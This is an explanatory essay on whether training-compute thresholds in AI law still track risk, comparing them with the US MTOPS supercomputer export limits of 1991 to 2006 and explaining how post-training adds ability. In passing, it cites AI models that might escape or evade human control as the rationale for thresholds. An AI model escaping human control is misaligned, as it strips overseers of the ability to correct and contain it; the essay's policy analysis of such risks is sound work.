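# Do training-compute thresholds still work? Post-training gains, small models and the lesson of the MTOPS export limits

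## What a compute threshold is and what it is meant to do

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra legal duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. Lawmakers are trying to cover the small number of models that might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure. They use computation as a proxy because dangerous ability is hard to test for, and nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take. For some years, the models trained with the most computation were also generally the most capable.

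That last fact is now less certain. Developers have learned to add substantial ability after the most expensive stage of training, transfer ability from large models to small ones, and get better results from finished models. Whether regulators can still use a fixed compute threshold to identify the models that matter depends on how large these gains are and what the law requires of developers who cross it.

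### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers usually quote operations per second, which corresponds to the car's speed, and some older rules, such as the MTOPS limits on computer exports, also measured speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold.

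Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Take a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that trains on D tokens (words or pieces of words). To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. To learn from that token, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole training text:

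C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out some smaller items, but developers still use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it and puts one omitted item, the core of the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, at about 2% of total pretraining compute. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For these models, N is adjusted to count only the activated parameters.

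Two recent Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) fall close to the European line of 10^25 operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its estimated training compute is about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the line. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion activated parameters. A model of that size crosses the line after about 16 trillion tokens, and if Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25.

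DeepSeek's 3% margin below the threshold could disappear. If attention accounted for the same 2% share of compute as in the Beam model, the estimate would rise to 9.9 × 10^24, and later training would need to add only about 1% more to reach the threshold. Whether the model meets the threshold would then depend on which stages of training the law counts.

### Where the compute goes

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict text from a very large dataset. The result is called the base model. Post-training is all later training that changes the model's parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a typical current version. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. It first fine-tunes the base model on chosen examples, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.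 Finally, it trains one model to match the outputs of all the specialists, which is called distillation. Once the model is in use, every answer uses some further compute, called inference compute.

In 2024, pretraining accounted for nearly all of the compute used to train a model. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. Published estimates of training compute therefore tend to cover only the final pretraining run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, and omit earlier test runs and later post-training. The thresholds don't count the compute used for inference, when a trained model answers users. A single answer needs far less compute than a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed training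 compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Why compute looked like a measure of ability

The case for using compute as a stand-in for ability rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. By their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. But the curve was regular enough that a developer could forecast the result of a huge run from small ones, and a regulator could reasonably suppose that more compute meant a better model.

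Early work gave some reason for caution, because it showed that the same amount of compute could produce noticeably different models, depending on how the developer split it between parameters and training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. It tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

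The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately go far past this ratio, because a small model trained on a lot of data takes little compute to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per activated parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents scaling laws as local fits to data rather than theorems, with slopes that differ from one setting to another.

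How well a model predicts text is also an imperfect guide to whether it can do anything dangerous. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers, though for many purposes a nearly right answer is still wrong. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can say something about its loss, less about its abilities, and even less about harm, which depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

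The practical advantages of a compute threshold were easier to defend. A developer can work out training compute from the design and planned dataset before training starts, so duties such as guarding the model against theft can apply during training. The calculation takes almost no effort, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's data or design. Cheating is also harder than with a test score, because cutting compute makes the model worse for a given training method, while a developer could hold down a benchmark result without weakening the model much.

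Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Universities and small firms would therefore mostly stay below the threshold without a special exemption. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold would protect these developers less over time.

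### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended compute thresholds while accepting that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argued that crossing a threshold should therefore trigger only light, provisional duties: notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be free to drop the precautions. They compared this to screening in other fields, where crossing a threshold triggers further checks or duties but does not prove harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users.

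Their defence also included a forecast that further gains from post-training would be incremental. They cited estimates that post-training could already improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but thought it unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pretraining. On that view, a regulator could count pretraining compute alone and, if worried, set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a buffer. The forecast matters a great deal because a model that falls below the threshold may never be tested, whereas testing can sort out models that the threshold catches unnecessarily.

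Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, took the opposite view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One objection was that no policy had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker's larger argument was that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation, tools and longer inputs all raised performance with little or no extra training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

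These comparisons are based on model size, not training compute. By the 6ND formula, a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little, so a win for the small model does not by itself show that compute has stopped mattering. The point about fine-tuning and tools is stronger, because the compute count leaves out those gains entirely.

Hooker also found the FLOP count too vaguely defined, which could matter a lot for mixture-of-experts models. If a regulator treated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as active, its estimated training compute would rise from 9.7 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although no computer performed most of those operations. A FLOP count also doesn't measure safety work, so two models can have the same count even if one had extensive safety training and the other had none.

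Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, regarded compute as a poor measure of risk and wanted thresholds to change over time and be used alongside other measures. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. The two sides mainly disagreed over how fast the link between compute and risk would weaken, and whether thresholds would be worth having as a crude filter in the meantime. Cohere, which as a developer had its own stake in the rules, turned Hooker's case into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) and warned that developers might game the thresholds. The objection persists in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites Hooker and calls the falling amount of compute needed for any given capability the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

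### What crossing a line can bring

How much a threshold's crudeness matters depends on what the threshold is for. A notification rule only requires the developer to tell the government about a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, worked mainly this way and introduced the first compute threshold to take effect. Companies had to report current or planned training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Transparency rules require more, such as a published safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

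Under licensing, a developer would need permission to go ahead. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A prohibition goes further still. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds at which training would have to pause.

Mistakes do much more harm as the rule attached to the threshold gets stricter. If a notification rule catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork. A licence requirement could delay the same model for months, and a ban would stop anyone from building it and finding out that it was harmless. Missing a dangerous model also does more harm under a licensing rule, because a government that relies mainly on licences may have no other safeguard against models below the threshold. *Risk thresholds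 for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter and letting tested capabilities trigger further safety measures before a company trains or releases a risky model.

The main lines so far keep to the milder end of the range, though the European one also requires developers to reduce risks:

| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings |
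|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notice to the government; reports on security and red-teaming |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Public safety framework; incident reports |
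| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, plus outside evaluation |

### Two kinds of error

A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that do not pose the risk it is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it leaves out models that do. The executive order's threshold for biology models could be criticized on both grounds. Hooker pointed out that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of about six without clearly presenting more risk than its predecessors. Galactica, a general science model with some ability to handle biological sequences, probably fell outside the rule because such sequences did not make up most of its training data.

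Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that it shouldn't and misses more that it should cover. As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more models cross it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be ordinary by the standards of their day. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations would need only about 1.3 × 10^24 after 27 months, well under the European threshold. Raising the threshold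 to exclude ordinary models would also exclude more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would cover more of both.

When judging any threshold of this kind, it helps to ask what it measured, what that quantity was a proxy for, what weakened the connection between the two, and how people responded.

Executive Order 14110 used total training operations as a proxy for a model's ability to help non-experts make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. The link between compute and these abilities had little time to weaken while the order was in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations (though the duty to report planned runs could have applied earlier). He revoked many of the previous administration's other orders along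 with it, so the repeal is poor evidence of how well the threshold worked. State legislators later used the order as a model for their own high compute thresholds.

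## The MTOPS limits on computer exports, 1991 to 2006

For fifteen years the United States used one number, a computer's theoretical speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether its companies could freely sell the machine abroad. A company needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a machine above the limit to a buyer in China or Russia. The government raised the limit from 195 MTOPS to 190,000 as computers improved, and stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

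The United States restricted computer exports before it began measuring computers in MTOPS. In 1949 the country and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to stop Western technology from strengthening the militaries of the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s Washington controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist governments. That became impossible once companies around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT. It still controlled the fastest models. Japan had begun to make these too, so from 1984 the American and Japanese governments coordinated sales of them, using a list of the ten or so most powerful machines.

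*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how a performance threshold replaced the list in June 1991. The two governments agreed to treat any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. Buyers in countries of concern then had to accept conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or limits on who could use it.

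The White House said its main worry was nuclear weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush later told Congress that the controls also mattered for code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. These uses required more than a fast computer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service, points out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as computing power. But a country that already had such data could use a fast machine to test less often and to hide its progress. The MTOPS rating was a proxy for the ability to do such calculations.

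### How to calculate an MTOPS rating

The measure's official name was Composite Theoretical Performance, or CTP. Its formula appears at the end of *Category 4*, the computer chapter, in the 2001 version of the US export control list. Exporters calculated CTP in three steps.

The exporter first calculated the rate, R, of each "computing element", roughly a unit inside a processor that does arithmetic. If the element took t microseconds to do a floating-point addition or multiplication (whichever was quicker), R was 1/t million operations per second. Whole-number arithmetic counted a third as much.

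The next step adjusted for word length, the number of bits that the element handles in one operation. The exporter multiplied R by

L = 1/3 + (word length)/96

so that a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. The product, R × L, was the element's theoretical performance, TP.

Finally, the exporter added up the elements, fastest first, with a discount on every one after the first:

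CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For processors that shared one memory, each C was 0.75. For processors with separate memories linked by special hardware, C started at 0.75 and fell in steps to 0.30 beyond the 256th processor, with a further cut in many cases if the links were slow. The discounts allowed for the time processors lose passing data to one another.

A processor that runs at 500 megahertz and completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle takes 0.002 microseconds per operation, so R is 500. The word-length factor is 1, so the processor rates 500 MTOPS. A machine with sixteen of these processors and a shared memory rates 500 + 15 × 0.75 × 500 = 6,125 MTOPS. This is just under 6,500, the level at which the main controls in *Category 4* began. The machine would exceed that level with eighteen processors.

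The same sixteen processors in sixteen desktop computers, connected by an office network, counted as sixteen separate computers of 500 MTOPS each, all far below the limit. Under the rules, exporters were not to add up machines joined by local networks or by any connection that software provides. This was a reasonable simplification in the early 1990s, because networks were ten to a hundred times worse at moving data than the links inside a parallel machine.

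The formula had critics before it took effect. Gordon Bell, in *If You Like Pointless Exercises* (1991), wrote that no machine could deliver the performance that a CTP rating implied, "because it has no physical significance". Bell had a commercial interest in the rules as chief scientist of the computer maker Stardent, but his objection was technical. The older American measure had roughly matched the peak speed that manufacturers advertised, and anyone could check it by experiment. CTP combined logic, whole-number and floating-point operations with word lengths and what Bell called random constants. A machine that was fast at simple logic on 16-bit data could earn the same rating as one built for 64-bit scientific arithmetic, although the two suit quite different tasks.

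Bell wanted the government to say what it was trying to prevent, whether weapons calculations or decryption, and then set the threshold as a score on one or two standard test programs, adjusted over time. He also warned that controls would push rivals to build substitutes out of many small machines, each below the threshold.

### How fast the limit rose

The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in the roughly fifty countries, including China and Russia, that US rules called Tier 3 from 1996. The first two rows give the general definition of a supercomputer, and slower machines could still need a licence for some destinations.

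| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | Civilian buyers only |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Announced in August; one limit for civilian and military buyers |
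| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Announced in January |
| April 2006 | – | New unit: 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The general control level, which applied to most of the world, rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, according to an archived page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that the ceiling for Tier 3 had already reached 190,000 in 2002.

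From February 1994 to March 2002 the limit grew 127-fold, or about 83% a year, doubling roughly every 14 months. From January 1996, when the limit was 7,000 MTOPS, to March 2002, it grew about 72% a year.

Ordinary processors improved more slowly than that. Intel's 386, released in 1985, rated about 6 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000. That is growth of 52% to 55% a year, or a doubling about every 19 months.

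The limit rose faster than chip performance because manufacturers were also putting more chips into ordinary machines. Silicon Graphics was the first workstation maker to sell a multiprocessor model, in 1988, and by 1995 every workstation maker had one. In August 2000 the limit equalled seven to nine of the fastest mass-market processors. In 2002 it equalled about 29 of Intel's new Itanium chips. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the government reportedly chose 190,000 MTOPS so that a popular server with 32 Itaniums could be exported to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

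### Ordinary products above the line

Within two years of its introduction, the limit covered too many computers. In February 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, whose machines film-makers used for the computer effects in *Jurassic Park*. An employee challenged him to lift the supercomputer controls because the company's workstations now exceeded them. The law also classed other workstation makers as supercomputer companies, with the paperwork and security conditions that applied to them. By 2004 new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit, and the slowest were about thirty times as powerful as a 1991 "supercomputer".

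In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government instead reviewed the limit occasionally. According to Goodman and colleagues, it usually did so after considerable pressure had built up from industry.

Computers at the old limits were still useful for designing weapons. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and the same calculations were just as useful to an air force in 2004, when any office computer had several times that power. But by then nearly everyone who bought such a computer wanted it for something else, and governments had no practical way to keep it from the few who wanted it for weapons. Officials raised the limit mostly for the second reason.

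### Permitted machines linked together

Raising the limit did much less to fix under-inclusion. A buyer who could not get one fast machine could link many slower ones into a cluster, using a network and software that divides the work among them. GAO, Congress's audit agency (then the General Accounting Office), examined the problem in *Export Controls* (2000), a report for the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It found the control system "ineffective".

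In May 1999, when the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries was 7,000 MTOPS, Commerce's technical advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Even after the limit rose in August 2000, clusters reached two and a half times the new limit. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". According to the laboratory, clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. The software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and university departments around the world taught the programming.

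The 70,000 figure should be treated with caution. GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, since this ignores the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. GAO noted that this might matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. A limit on single machines could still have been effective for problems that cannot be divided among separate machines, but the President's report of August 2000 did not identify which uses involved such problems.

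Besides clustering, buyers could get around the limit by upgrading a computer after purchase. By 1995 a customer could buy a small multiprocessor server for a few hundred thousand dollars and later add processors without the manufacturer's help. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a 1999 report by a House committee on China, relays a Defense Department warning that a buyer could declare a system below 7,000 MTOPS and then upgrade it with processors below 2,000 MTOPS, without anyone having to tell the Commerce Department.

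Others built their own machines, as Bell had predicted. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray in 1986 under conditions that shut out the country's scientists. Indian engineers, frustrated by the cost and the restrictions, turned to parallel computers made from commercially available chips. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 of their Param machines, some in Russia, Germany and Canada.

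The advisory committee looked at three replacements for MTOPS: counting processors, measuring power consumption and using a standard test program. None would have dealt with clusters. Controlling network equipment might have done so in principle, but manufacturers in many countries already sold it cheaply. Livermore's analysis discussed raising the limit to whatever a cluster could achieve, then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. This would have made the rules consistent by ending controls on computers below that level. The January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS had much the same effect.

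### How the government justified its numbers

Two embarrassing incidents had made Congress suspicious of the increases. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly acquired 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military research institute in Changsha obtained a Sun computer in 1997 through a distributor in Hong Kong. In a November 1997 law, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of the security agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could already supply such machines, all the military uses buyers could make of them, and what those uses would mean for US security.

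GAO found the reports of 2000 inadequate on each count. The President's August report was meant to justify a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications that ran on machines up to that level, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The August report mentioned 22. It discussed clustering in general terms but left out that clusters had already passed the proposed limit. On security, it gave only general assurances that most countries would struggle to use such computers for military purposes.

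Officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because industry had told them that eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001. This was a sensible way to avoid controlling mass-market products, but no one had worked out what China or Russia could do with 28,000 MTOPS that they could not do with 20,000. GAO had made the same complaint in 1998, when it found that the executive branch had identified the levels at which particular countries might use such computers for nuclear weapons, but not for any other purpose. The Defense Department replied in 2000 that its examples were illustrations, because the military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous". That may well have been true, but it weakens the case for any particular limit.

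Congress's waiting period also became a problem. The licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in October 2000, but the notification level could not rise to match it until 26 February 2001. In the meantime, companies had to give notice of sales that no longer needed a licence. By then, the licence limit had already risen to 85,000. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, and the next change to the notification level took effect in March 2001.

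In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but was keeping them because the law required it. GAO, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, all called for an end to MTOPS within a few months of one another. In May 2003 the House of Representatives nevertheless voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

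### The Stanford test

In 1995, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a better way to choose the limit. They argued that computer export controls work only if all three of their premises hold: some important military problems require high-performance computers, some countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and governments can control the machines.

They derived a range for the limit from these premises. The lower bound is the power of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. The limit should also lie below the power required for the least demanding military use that needs more than this. If no important use needs more power than the uncontrollable machines provide, no limit is defensible.

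The study based its lower bound on how hard a machine was to track. Small size, a low starting price, easy upgrades and sales through dealers all made tracking harder. Large numbers of units did too, and manufacturers thought that they would lose track somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. The study also assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once a second-hand market had formed. It put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

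For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military applications for the least powerful computer that would do the job. One group of research and development uses began at around 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at 10,000. A limit of 7,000 therefore fitted the evidence, and the government adopted it as the civilian limit in January 1996. GAO later summarized the study's reasoning that controlling anything slower would cost too much, achieve less and less, and damage the credibility of the whole system.

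The test also shows how such a limit expires. As algorithms improve, a given military problem tends to need less computing power, while the machines whose export cannot be controlled become more powerful. The range of defensible limits therefore closes unless new, more demanding uses keep appearing. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, but the government left the limit at 7,000 for three and a half years. If their forecast was right, the limit was below the lower bound from about 1997 and so could not be defended under their test.

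The Bureau of Export Administration, then the Commerce Department's export office, acknowledged that the 1995 study had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Military uses were plentiful, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that would be severely held back without computing power that export controls could still restrict.

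The method had two weak spots. The 1995 study gave clusters little weight, on the grounds that a loosely connected system is less broadly useful than a single machine with the same nominal power. This was fair in 1995, but four years later clusters had reached ten times the limit. The second premise was also weak. The 1998 study asked the US national security community which countries could make productive use of high-performance computers, and for what, but received few answers. The test identifies the information a government needs, but in this case the government had not collected it.

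### What the controls achieved

The controls could be justified even if some countries evaded them. According to Goodman and colleagues, a principal justification was that they slowed buyers down. A country that evaded them paid more, waited longer, went without the manufacturer's training and support, and risked discovery. It might also have to settle for a worse technical approach. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of successful covert purchase and use during the Cold War.

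The computers that the Soviet Union and China built themselves are consistent with a real delay. The most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million floating-point operations per second, well below the 160 million of the Cray-1, an American machine from the 1970s. China began work on a Cray-1 equivalent in 1978, and a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second passed state testing in 1983. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to export controls, because both countries also had weak microelectronics industries, and the Soviet machines might have lagged anyway.

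By the mid-1990s the delay was shrinking. The multiprocessor servers that the Stanford study classed as uncontrollable were affordable, ran for years without the manufacturer's help and changed hands unnoticed. Their buyers avoided most of the difficulties that had made controls worthwhile.

The controls also gave the government information. From licence applications and advance notices, it learned who wanted fast computers and where the machines were going, and manufacturers' service engineers could notice when a customer used a machine for something other than its stated purpose. The government did learn about the computers in Sarov and Changsha. The Sun machine came back to the United States in November 1997, and after two years of negotiation Russia moved the IBM computers to a commercial centre.

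Checks were much weaker than the rules implied. China did not allow post-delivery inspections until 1998, and the House select committee on China reported that US officials had inspected only one high-performance computer there. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official put the backlog of inspections at about 700, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. The committee also judged, in *High Performance Computers*, that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work. This supports the original worry and suggests that the controls had not prevented such use.

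McLoughlin and Fergusson report that those who wanted to keep MTOPS argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and that it gave companies and officials a common classification that they could update. The cost to industry had also become fairly small by then, partly because the limit had risen so far that few sales reached it. US exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004, about 3% of all US exports of such goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software bound for China totalled $35 million that fiscal year.

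### Adjusted Peak Performance and the return to chips

The government replaced the measure in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) conceded that CTP had "been unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology", and its explanation was similar to Bell's complaint fifteen years earlier. Cheap processors had acquired special instructions for sound and video, which perform many operations on short words. CTP counted these operations, so it overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector supercomputers were expensive, built to order and more important for military work.

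The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on words of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others, and states the result in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion. The weights came from how the two types performed on a range of real applications, so the measure tracked useful work more closely than CTP did.

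The change of unit also raised the limit substantially. A machine with ordinary processors and a shared memory, doing only 64-bit arithmetic, would have hit the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS at about 0.25 trillion operations per second. The new limit was roughly ten times higher for such a machine and a little over three times higher for a comparable vector machine. The bureau said that it had taken account of Chinese clusters that were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The higher limit sharply reduced over-inclusion. The new rule no longer restricted the level of computing power that clusters already provided, and concentrated on specialized machines that were harder to imitate. Later versions of the control list kept the unit and raised the limit.

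In January 2003 the government had also lifted controls on most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, but kept them on sales to military users in countries such as China and Russia and to states it accused of supporting terrorism. Goodman and colleagues had observed in 1995 that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable component, and the microprocessor, an obvious candidate for that component, was now largely uncontrolled.

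Two decades after the clustering debate, the United States returned to controlling components when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced new limits on advanced computing chips. These limits apply however the buyer later connects the chips, so they avoid the problem that sixteen processors in sixteen boxes posed for CTP. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the performance limits only a year later, replacing a four-part definition with two simpler ones. As ordinary products improve, these limits too have begun to cover some general-purpose processors.

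## How much post-training adds to the same base model

Buyers got past the MTOPS limits by linking machines that each stayed below the limit. AI developers can add ability with little effect on the compute count just by training the same base model further. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 rest on base models that predict text about equally well, yet o1 scores some 15 points higher on an index of general capability, a gain that now takes the best models about a year. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. Developers have since used far more compute at this stage, and because the laws count that too, the gap between the compute count and ability may narrow somewhat.

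### From a base model to a reasoning model

A base model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to continue it well. Given a maths question, it may produce a correct solution, a typical student's mistake or a second question, because its training text contains all of these. Post-training changes which continuation is most likely.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They write or find examples of requests with good answers, then train the model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token, as in pretraining but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text.

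Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check an answer. A program can compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run its code against a set of tests. In a common version, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ. The checking program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and adjusts the parameters so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

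Suppose 2 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.125, so each correct attempt counts for +0.875 and each wrong one for −0.125. Over many problems, the model gets more answers right on the first try. It also picks up habits the successful attempts share, such as splitting a problem into steps or rechecking a doubtful result, without anyone having to specify them. Models given a lot of this training write out long working before they answer, and the industry calls them reasoning models.

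Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from solving about 10% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to solving 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

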